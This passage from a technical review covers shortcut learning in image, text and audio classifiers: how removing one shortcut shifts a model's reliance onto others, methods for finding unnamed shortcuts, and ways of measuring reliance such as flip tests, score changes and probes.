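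Suppose a model can use only one feature, the task feature is always right, and it takes 600 more bits to describe than either shortcut. Correcting the errors of a shortcut that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the task feature gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If only a shortcut that is right 90% of the time remains, corrections take 0.47 bits per example and the threshold drops to about 1,300. Removing the stronger shortcut could therefore lead the model to the task feature if it has 1,500 examples, but only to the weaker shortcut if it has 1,000.

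### Tests on images

Alavi first checked the additive rule in simulations that met its assumptions. With 100,000 training examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted model on 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, and all the disagreements were at scores close to zero. The rule predicted that a group would become misclassified in 813 cases, and 98.4% of those changes occurred. These results mainly confirm the algebra, so the tests on neural networks are more informative.

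For the first of these tests, Alavi added four shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The shortcuts were a patch in one corner, a slight colour tint, a coloured border and a faint striped pattern. Each matched the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Alavi then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, using five random seeds for each.

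The ordinary model scored 99.2% on data like its training set and 0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% when debiasing covered all four shortcuts, and much lower when it covered only some of them.

| Number of shortcuts covered | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

This fits the condition for sufficient coverage, because the cat-or-dog feature was weaker than each of the shortcuts. When Alavi covered a shortcut that pointed to the right answer in a group where another, uncovered shortcut pointed to the wrong one, accuracy on that group fell by an average of 32.7 points. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of all 512 combinations of existing coverage, newly covered shortcut and group, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

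The second test used more realistic images from a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and the presence or absence of a watermark matched the type of bird in 90%. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Shortcut covered | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
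|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Covering the background reduced accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy by 26.9 points. The linear model would classify either all the images in a group correctly or all of them incorrectly. Real photographs vary in how clearly they show the bird, so removing a background cue that had offset the watermark changes the answer on only some of them.

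The table also supports the prediction that a covered shortcut stops affecting the answer. After Alavi covered the background, the model scored 93.5% when only the watermark misled it and 93.4% in the worst group, where the background misled it too. When Alavi covered the watermark, the two scores were also close, at 86.2% and 85.8%.

The third test added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images, including a central dot and a small checkerboard. Alavi covered the original four but not the new ones. On the 15 groups where only new shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. It fell significantly in 11 of those groups and rose in none. Accuracy on data like the training set barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.2%, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

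A model that relied equally on the four uncovered shortcuts and ignored the task feature would get almost the same result. It would be right on the four groups where one shortcut misled, wrong on the five where three or four did, and guessing on the six where two did, for an average accuracy of 46.7%. The actual model had moved to the remaining shortcuts without learning to tell cats from dogs.

### Which explanation fits the results?

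The removed shortcut had been offsetting another, which explains much of what Alavi observed. For each CIFAR-10 image, Alavi measured how much a shortcut changed the model's output, then subtracted that amount to predict the effect of covering the shortcut. The predictions used only the model from before the shortcut was covered, so they assumed that retraining would change nothing else. They still had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes in group accuracy.

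The same pattern appeared when Alavi trained only a linear classifier on CLIP's fixed features, so the effect does not require learning new features. The classifier could still have given the existing features different weights.

There are also signs of stronger learning. Alavi measured each shortcut's salience in the image networks as the average change in output when only that shortcut changed. Raw saliences are not directly comparable between runs because the output scale varies, but their ratios are more informative.

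| Shortcuts covered | Border salience | Stripe salience | Tint salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Patch | 5.65 | 3.66 | 2.56 |
| Patch and border | covered | 6.12 | 2.95 |

The border was about twice as strong as the tint both before and after Alavi covered the patch, which fits the idea that the remaining weights keep their proportions. But the stripes were only as strong as the tint at first, and became about twice as strong after Alavi covered both the patch and the border. One of the five ordinary models had barely used the stripes, which lowered the initial average for the stripes. The other four models still averaged only about 4.4, so that one model does not account for the whole increase.

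The eight-shortcut test gives similar evidence. One of the three ordinary models that Alavi checked did not use the checkerboard. After Alavi covered the first four shortcuts, the checkerboard's average salience was about the same as that of the other uncovered shortcuts. This suggests that retraining made at least one model learn a shortcut it had previously ignored.

A more direct test would measure the effect of w2 relative to t in the same model, before and after removing w1. The ratio should stay the same if only the counterweight is lost, and rise if training strengthens w2. Another test would retrain the last layer alone and, separately, the whole network, starting from the same model and using the same data. A larger shift after retraining the whole network would suggest that it had learned new features. The UrbanCars comparison between deep feature reweighting and subsampling is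 similar, but the two methods also differed in how much of the labelled shortcut they removed.

Repeating the test with more training data could further distinguish the explanations. In Alavi's model, losing a counterweight has the same effect even with unlimited data, but the effect Khani and Liang describe should shrink as more examples determine the weights. They found that the accuracy gap between models with and without a spurious feature narrowed with more data, but they didn't test whether a second spurious feature also became less important.

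### Where the predictions failed

Alavi's rule predicts that covering another shortcut won't affect a group whose misleading shortcuts are all covered already. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on these groups fell by an average of 8.5 points. Most of the loss came from covering the last shortcut, which reduced accuracy by an average of 24.5 points.

The likely reason is that the rule describes examples where the task feature is right. The network mistakes some photographs of cats for dogs, and a correct shortcut had been compensating for those errors. In the first worked example, the model is right on 96.7% of ordinary data when it uses both shortcuts and on 80% when it uses neither. Removing shortcuts therefore lowers accuracy when the task feature is unreliable, even if the method causes no other damage.

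The prediction also failed in simulations where Alavi edited only half of the training examples. Just 35% of the expected losses occurred, because the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 40.3% when half of the examples were edited and 70.9% when all of them were. Many debiasing methods remove a shortcut only partly, so the exact rule may not apply to them.

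Worst-group accuracy also fell in two of the 32 steps that covered one more CIFAR-10 shortcut, by 0.8 and 0.9 points. Accuracy was already below 4% in both cases, and the worst group's average margin rose in all 32 steps, so the two falls are weak evidence against the claim that more coverage never hurts the worst group.

Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint, and its network experiments need independent replication. The planned strengths for the CIFAR-10 shortcuts gave inconsistent results between runs, so Alavi adjusted them. The experiment may therefore show a clearer pattern than most datasets would.

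Alavi discloses extensive use of generative AI to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Alavi reports reviewing all of this work and using a separate AI review to check the proofs for errors. The additive rule for logistic regression follows from Bayes' rule, so it is easy to check by hand. The experimental results depend much more on the code being correct.

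## Can a method remove shortcuts that nobody has named?

Several debiasing methods can remove some of a dataset's shortcuts without being given a description of them, but these methods rely on other information, such as an assumption about what a model learns first, validation data in which the shortcuts fail, or a description of the task. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that training data alone can't determine which features are shortcuts.

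### Weak models as shortcut detectors

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, proposed self-debiasing, which replaces the hand-built bias-only model with a briefly trained copy of the main model. They expected such a copy to rely mostly on shortcuts, because shortcuts are usually simple patterns. The procedure is:

1. Train a copy of the main model on a small random sample of the training set. For MultiNLI, this meant three passes over 2,000 of about 392,000 examples.
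2. Run this shallow model on the remaining examples and record p, the probability it gives to each correct label.
3. Train the main model with reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization, using these values of p.

To check their assumption, they added a number to 30% of MultiNLI's training hypotheses. The number matched the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on a test set where the number was always right and almost 0% on one where it was always wrong. But a number that encodes the label is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be, so the result may not extend to subtler shortcuts.

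The shallow model's settings were chosen without looking at any challenge set. The model had to label 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and make more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. The method assumes that a model meeting these thresholds has learned the shortcuts but little of the task.

Utama and colleagues claim that self-debiasing improves challenge-set scores as much as prior knowledge of the shortcut does. Their HANS scores support this.

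| Method | Bias model built for word overlap | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 67.7% |

Ordinary BERT scored 61.5%. The scores in the middle column come from earlier papers, so differences of about a point aren't very informative. Self-debiasing lost more accuracy on ordinary data, though. With product of experts, it scored 2.2 points lower on MultiNLI than the version built for word overlap, probably because the shallow model flagged more examples, which left the main model less to learn from. Gradually flattening p during training recovered 1.2 of those points but lowered the HANS score to 66.8%.

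The evidence from other tasks is mixed. On a fact-checking challenge set, self-debiasing gained 2 to 3 points, slightly less than methods built for the known shortcut. On the non-paraphrases in PAWS, self-debiased reweighting raised the F1 score from 17.6 to 69.9, while the known-shortcut version reached 51.2. But its score on the paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 43.7, so part of the gain may come from the model answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

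Alavi found a much larger difference on HANS. Product of experts scored 59.8% with a weak bias model and 69.8% with a bias model built for word overlap, while ordinary training scored 59.0%. The weak model raised accuracy on the non-entailed half from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the model built for overlap raised it to 58.5%. The two papers may have used different weak models, which would explain some of the disagreement.

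Sanh and colleagues (2021) also use a weak model. According to Lin and colleagues, the method focuses training on the examples that the weak model gets wrong, because models of limited capacity tend to learn shortcuts.

### Can a weak model cover several shortcuts?

A weak model could cover w1 and w2 together if it learns both. In the earlier worked example, each shortcut is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. A weak model that combines them gives the correct label a probability of about 0.988 when both are right, 0.5 when they disagree and 0.012 when both are wrong. Reweighting by 1 − p then has this effect:

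| w1 | w2 | Share of examples | Weight (1 − p) | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| right | wrong | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| wrong | right | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.010 |

Each shortcut now predicts the correct label in exactly half of the weighted data, so neither helps the main model. But if the weak model learns only w1, w2 still predicts the correct label in 90% of the weighted data, as it did with a hand-built bias-only model. If the weak model learns part of the task feature, reweighting also discards examples the main model could have learned the task from.

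Utama and colleagues found signs that their shallow models picked up more than one shortcut. They trained ten on MultiNLI with different random seeds. The models scored 79% to 85% on examples that a word-overlap classifier could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. For a hypothesis-only classifier, the ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. Examples that these classifiers can solve may also be easier for other reasons, so the differences don't prove that the shallow models used both shortcuts.

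They also tested whether debiasing had introduced other unwanted patterns by running models trained on MultiNLI on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularization aimed at word overlap improved accuracy on two of them and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. The self-debiased version improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These results are encouraging, but most of the differences are small. Meissner and colleagues' weak bias models, by contrast, raised HANS scores but lowered accuracy on entailed pairs with negation.

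### Training order decides which shortcut is targeted

Four methods that Li and colleagues tested on images infer shortcut labels from the way a model learns:

- LfF (learning from failure) assumes that a network learns the shortcut earlier than the task, and uses this to estimate how far each example fits the shortcut.
- JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*, trains a model briefly, then gives extra weight to the examples with high losses.
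- EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a briefly trained model to divide the data into groups, then looks for features that predict the label equally well in each.
- DebiAN trains its reference model alongside the main model instead of fixing it at an early stage.

On UrbanCars, the results for JTT and EIIL depended on how long the reference model had trained. The gaps below are in percentage points.

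| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| DebiAN | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

JTT and EIIL narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap with one pass, but did the reverse with two. DebiAN had little effect on either gap.

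Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which an ordinary model learned the cues. They measured how often its predictions matched the background, the object and the car in validation images with balanced cues, where a model that ignored a cue would match it 50% of the time. After one pass over the training data, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images, the object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two passes, they matched the background and the object in about 71% each and the car in 63.4%.

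A model that follows the background makes most of its mistakes on images where the background misleads. Giving those images extra weight therefore targets the background and leaves the object as the hidden bias. After the second pass, the model relied on the two cues equally, and both methods then targeted the object much more strongly than the background. Equal reliance doesn't fully explain that difference, but the stopping point clearly changed which cue the methods targeted.

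The training labels don't show whether one pass or two is better. Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop, as in their other UrbanCars tests, and this requires validation labels for the background and the object. JTT's designers also used a small annotated validation set to choose settings, according to Lin and colleagues. These methods don't need shortcut labels for the training set, but someone still has to name the shortcuts to label the validation set.

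### The same data can fit two different tasks

More careful tuning would not remove the need for outside information. In Lin and colleagues' example, two features, A and B, each point to one of two equally common labels. The training data contain these combinations:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| A and B | 63.75% |
| Only A | 11.25% |
| Only B | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

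A therefore matches the label in 75% of examples and B in 85%. Two different scenarios could have produced this table, and in both the data come from two equally large sources.

- In one world, A is the task feature. It determines the label, with 25% noise, in both sources. B is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- In the other world, B is the task feature. It determines the label, with 15% noise, in both sources. A is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

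Mixing the sources and discarding the record of where each example came from makes the two datasets identical. Any training method will then produce the same model in both worlds, apart from random variation, even though the model should use A in one and B in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever data from the kind of process they study includes a shortcut, a second world could have produced the same data but would require the model to use a different feature.

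Alavi argues that this can do damage on inputs where A and B point to different labels. If the task feature is right on these inputs, the correct answer is A's label in the world where A is the task feature and B's label in the world where B is. A classifier that is right about such an input in one world must be wrong about it in the other, so its accuracies on these inputs add up to 100%, and in at least one world it can do no better than guessing.

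Lin and colleagues used coloured pictures of handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. In one dataset, the label depended on the digit's shape, and colour was the shortcut. The other dataset reversed these roles. In testing, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is the task | Test accuracy when colour is the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
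| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, given the source of each example | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the task feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did well when the task was to predict shape and badly when it was to predict colour. It apparently treated colour as the shortcut both times, which was correct only for the first dataset. Good results on a benchmark where the easily learned feature is also the shortcut therefore don't show that a method can recognise shortcuts in general.

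### What extra information breaks the tie?

In the two-world example, a record of which source each data point came from is enough to tell the two worlds apart. In the first world, A matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while B matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second, B matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, and A's rate differs between them. Invariant risk minimization favors features whose relation to the label stays the same across sources, which is why it did well on both digit datasets.

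Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces the record of sources with other information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. It searches for a way to divide the data by this information that makes the model's features predict the label as inconsistently as possible, then trains the model to avoid the inconsistent features. Two conditions must hold:

- Once the task features are known, the extra information says nothing more about the label.
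- For every shortcut, some division of the data by the extra information changes how well that shortcut predicts the label.

A shortcut that is equally reliable at every time and place does not meet the second condition, so it stays in the model. The method also cannot derive the extra information from the training examples themselves, because if it could divide the data freely by input and label, it could make even the task feature look unreliable.

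One test of ZIN used CelebA photographs, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut. Ordinary training had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN also scored 47.6% when given one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization, given gender labels, scored 75.0%. ZIN could therefore improve on ordinary training without gender labels, but it needed attributes related to gender.

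Validation data can also help a method distinguish shortcuts from the features it should use. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that Alavi tested, uses held-out images with ordinary class labels to find shortcut directions in a network's features, then retrains the last layer. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% without group labels. However, the held-out UrbanCars images are balanced, so neither the background nor the object predicts the car type in them. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images, the held-out images came from the training distribution, and the method did no better than ordinary training. But it also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%, so balanced validation data may not be the only explanation for its gains.

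### Proposing edits automatically

An edit that changes a shortcut but not the label provides information that the original data lack. Alavi built PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) around such edits:

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to held-out images and use an automatic validator to reject any that appear to change the task feature.
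3. Measure how much each type changes the model's output, and keep the types that change it significantly more than irrelevant edits such as slight cropping.
4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Drop the type if the share that changed the task feature could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the model on edited images with their original labels, and penalise differences between its predictions for the original and the edited copy.
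6. Repeat until no new type has a significant effect.

Step 3 measures how much the model's output changes rather than how often its answer changes, because shortcuts can hide one another. When the cat and dog images contained eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the output-based test found all eight in every run.

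PEEL still needs a list of edits. Its mistake-driven version, MD-PEEL, generates the list from the model's errors:

1. For each class, collect held-out images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence.
2. Caption both sets with a vision-language model and find concepts that are more common in one set.
3. Use a language model to turn the differences into hypotheses, such as "forest backgrounds are more common in the confident set". Discard any that describe the object itself.
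4. Turn each remaining hypothesis into instructions to add or remove the feature. Carry these out with a ready-made edit or an image generator.
5. Test, audit and retrain as in PEEL.

The table compares worst-group accuracy. Exact edits are ready-made operations that each benchmark allows, such as swapping the background behind a cut-out bird. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermarks | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
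|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL nearly matched the 98.2% scored on the watermarked birds by a version of PEEL that started from a hand-written list. When MD-PEEL had no class labels for finding mistakes, it used low confidence and disagreement between two models instead, and chose the same edits.

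But the exact-edit result tests whether the language model can select from known edits more than whether it can discover new shortcuts. The model could choose only a background swap, a watermark change, an object swap or none of these, so the method could not test hypotheses about sailboats or seagulls. The step that discards descriptions of the object also relies on knowing what the task is about, which is the kind of information that Lin and colleagues' theorem requires.

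Generated edits are not limited to a fixed menu, but many did not work. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. This understates the editor's success, since some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to replace the background. None of the three image editors that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark, and no run with generated edits kept a hypothesis about watermarks, so the watermark stayed a hidden bias. Alavi also ran only one round of discovery with generated edits, whereas in one exact-edit run the watermark appeared only in the second round, after the background had been covered.

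On CelebA, the audit rejected direct edits of gender. One run kept hypotheses about beards and a sports stadium, and the other two kept none. Generated edits were more useful on Spawrious, which has no ready-made edits. They raised worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% on one version and from 34.1% to 46.5% on another.

MD-PEEL also missed the best-known shortcuts in MultiNLI, word overlap and negation. The shortcuts it confirmed were mostly about writing style. It searched for differences in wording and style but had no direct way to represent how a premise and its hypothesis relate. In one run, it discarded negation as a candidate shortcut because it classed it as part of the task. It scored 62.8% on HANS, less than the 64.7% from applying all 12 available kinds of rewrite without searching for shortcuts first.

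### When an accepted edit changes the task

Suppose an image generator is asked to put a waterbird on land but also turns it into a landbird. If the validator accepts the edit, the picture keeps the label "waterbird", and training on it weakens the link between the bird's shape and the label.

In Alavi's additive model, suppose the task feature is right with probability p and a fraction δ of accepted edits reverse it. Its reliability in the edited data is then

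p_δ = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

If one shortcut remains uncovered and is right with probability u, the task feature outweighs it only if p_δ is greater than u. This means that δ must satisfy

δ < (p − u) / (2p − 1)

If the task feature is always right and the watermark is right 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. If the method covers both shortcuts, u is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. Covering more shortcuts therefore lets the method tolerate more bad edits.

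Alavi tested this on the watermarked birds by pasting in a bird of the other type while keeping the label. With only the background covered, a 5% error rate reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. On images with swapped birds, the share of the model's answers that matched the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

The damage appeared at 5%, half the predicted limit of 10%. That prediction assumed classes of equal size, but waterbirds make up only about 21% of the images. Correcting for this reduces the limit to about 3% with only the background covered and 21% with both shortcuts covered. The corrected limits fit the results better, but Alavi calculated them after the original prediction failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

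The penalty in PEEL's retraining step can make bad edits more harmful. It pushes the model to give the same output before and after an edit, so if the edit swaps the bird, the model learns to ignore the bird. With both shortcuts covered and an error rate of 10%, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

A single bad edit can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy if the uncovered shortcut never fails in training. For example, an edit might produce a picture of a landbird with the wrong label, "waterbird", and the watermark typical of waterbirds. In the additive model, this picture looks the same as a correctly labelled landbird with a misleading watermark, so a model that fits the wrong label must misclassify the correctly labelled bird. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one such edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights restored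 some tolerance for errors.

Error rates above 5% are realistic for automatic editing. One editor, InstructPix2Pix, often redrew the whole image, and between 38.5% and 81.4% of its accepted edits altered the bird or car. Protecting the object with an outline almost eliminated this damage, but doing so again required knowing which part of the image mattered for the task.

An audit can catch some bad edits. When Alavi included bird swaps among PEEL's candidates, the audit found that all 50 sampled swaps were wrong and dropped them. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. But the audit had access to the correct answers for these artificial images. On ordinary photographs, Alavi used other models as judges, which can make mistakes.

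Alavi also trained a second network to generate edits that changed the classifier's output, with CLIP as the validator. This network often painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that altered the task feature. With a perfect validator, the network produced almost no useful edits, so better validation alone was not enough to discover the shortcuts. Neither version clearly improved on ordinary training.

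## How can reliance on a hidden shortcut be measured?

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers must separate it from the rest of the input. They can plant the shortcut, label the examples that contain it, or edit it and see whether the model's output changes. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same model. If nobody has thought of the shortcut, researchers must first find candidates.

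### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can directly measure reliance on a shortcut by planting it in the data, as in the BERT experiment. But planted shortcuts may be easier to learn than natural ones, and measuring reliance on them doesn't reveal what other shortcuts a real dataset contains.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted natural sounds in their datasets by choosing which recordings to include. Their classifiers had to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In the biased applause dataset, every applause clip also contained laughter and no other clip did. The clean version had no laughter. They built a similar pair for each of the other sounds, with 500 clips per class, 50 of them for testing.

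The table shows how well each model distinguished the target sound from the others. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on all other clips, so guessing would give 50%.

| Target sound and shortcut | Biased training, shortcut present | Biased training, shortcut absent | Clean training, shortcut present | Clean training, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
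| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 85.6% |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned if the biased model did significantly better when the shortcut was present. Four of the five shortcuts met this standard. The exception was the clock, which predicted the dog label perfectly in training, so a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will rely on a shortcut.

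They say this comparison isolates the shortcut's effect, but the two test sets contain different clips of the target sound. The clean model also did 8.3 points better on bird clips with wind, so easier clips may explain almost half of the biased model's 17.6-point drop. For applause, the clean model did 9.8 points worse on clips with laughter, which suggests that the biased model's 7.5-point drop understates its reliance on the shortcut. These estimates are rough because each score has a margin of error of about six points.

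### Group gaps and edit tests

A group gap is the same kind of comparison on existing data, such as between accuracy on waterbirds over water and over land. Measuring it requires a shortcut label for every test example, and Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available. As with the bird clips, one group may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

An edit test avoids this by comparing an input with an altered copy of itself. The researcher changes one feature, leaves the rest alone, and calculates one of two numbers:

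flip rate = share of inputs for which the predicted label changes

score change = average of |score after the edit − score before it|

The score is the model's margin, meaning how far it favours one label over the other.

Alavi reported flip rates alongside worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The edit placed the same bird on a new, randomly chosen background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by a new background |
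|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| PEEL, last layer only | 87.7% | 3.4% |
| PEEL, whole network | 94.0% | 1.5% |

DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer PEEL, but swapping the background changed DFR's predictions more than twice as often as PEEL's. The background test gives PEEL an advantage because Alavi trained it on this kind of swap.

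A model can also have a small group gap and a high flip rate. After training with Just Train Twice (JTT), the background gap on UrbanCars was 1.2 points, compared with 8.3 after ordinary training, but swapping the background still changed 14.6% of the answers. Some swaps make right answers wrong and others make wrong answers right, and the gap measures only the net effect. The background gap also leaves out images in which the object is misleading, where the background may have more influence.

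### Why redundant shortcuts escape a flip test

When several shortcuts point to the same answer, changing one may not change the model's answer, because the others still support it. This is why the flip test in Alavi's eight-shortcut experiment detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score test detected all eight in every run.

Alavi gives an example of the problem. Suppose the task feature adds 1 to a linear model's score for the correct label, and two shortcuts add 0.8 each. When all three favor the correct label, the score is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the answer stays the same and both flip rates are zero. But if both shortcuts favor the wrong label, the score is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the model is wrong. Measuring the change in score would detect each shortcut, since reversing either one lowers the score by 1.6.

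The problem gets worse with more shortcuts. Suppose eight equally strong shortcuts each match the label in 95% of images, independently of one another, and the model makes little use of the task feature. Changing one shortcut can alter the model's answer only when the other seven are split four to three, which happens in about 0.4% of images. If every shortcut were random in the test images, about 55% of them would have such a split. A flip test would then be far more sensitive, but building that test set requires knowing the other seven shortcuts.

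A score test can err in the opposite direction by detecting a shortcut too weak to change any answer, so a positive result shows dependence but not necessarily harm.

The test also needs a good comparison edit, because almost any large change to an image moves the score. In one version, Alavi compared each candidate edit with a slight blur and a small change in brightness. That version wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It also confirmed 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts that retraining had already covered.

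The images in this test started with unusually high or low scores, and a large edit tends to move such scores towards the middle. When Alavi used the placebo edits as the comparison instead, both kinds of false alarm disappeared and all the first-round findings remained. Alavi made this change after seeing the main results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

### Can a shortcut remain inside a debiased model?

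A model might stop following a shortcut while its internal activations still carry information about it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from another model's activations. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on BERT's representation of each sentence pair. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, and another whether the hypothesis contained one of 27 negative words.

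They measured how easily a probe could learn each property with the online coding method that Ravichander and colleagues used for task difficulty:

compression = bits needed to encode the answers by guessing / bits needed with the probe

Higher compression means the property is easier to read from the representation. The table gives results for word overlap on MultiNLI, together with accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

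| Model | Compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, bias model built for overlap | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularization, bias model trained on a small sample | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, very small bias model | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Every debiased model relied less on overlap in its answers, yet overlap was easier to read from its activations. Strengthening debiased focal loss also increased compression. A plausible reason is that a model must recognise overlap to treat overlapping pairs differently, but Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this. Debiasing had little effect on how easily probes could read nine linguistic properties, such as tense, so the change was fairly specific to the shortcuts.

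Compression and robustness were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, but each correlation came from only six to eight models. Some individual results did not fit this pattern. On SNLI, two methods lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1 while still improving HANS accuracy. For negation words on MultiNLI, some debiased models had slightly higher compression but did no better on the hard test set.

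These results don't show that debiased models use overlap more, because a model can contain information it doesn't use. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained two models to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. In the first model's training set, almost every blond person was a woman and almost everyone else was a man. The second model's training set was much more balanced.

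A probe for gender scored 0.982 on the first model's activations and 0.972 on the second's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models contained almost the same information about gender, but the first did much worse on its worst-performing group. Removing the direction that encoded gender from the biased models did not change their classification performance.

For a hidden shortcut, probing has the further limitation that the researcher must already have named the property to label the probe's training data.

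### Proposing candidates and testing them with edits

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The pipeline removes duplicates, repairs faulty code and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
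3. It examines cases where a pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. It drops the pattern if the classifier does not predict that label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the answer still holds.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 0.03 on average.

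On MultiNLI, steps 1 and 2 produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by about 10 in the data.

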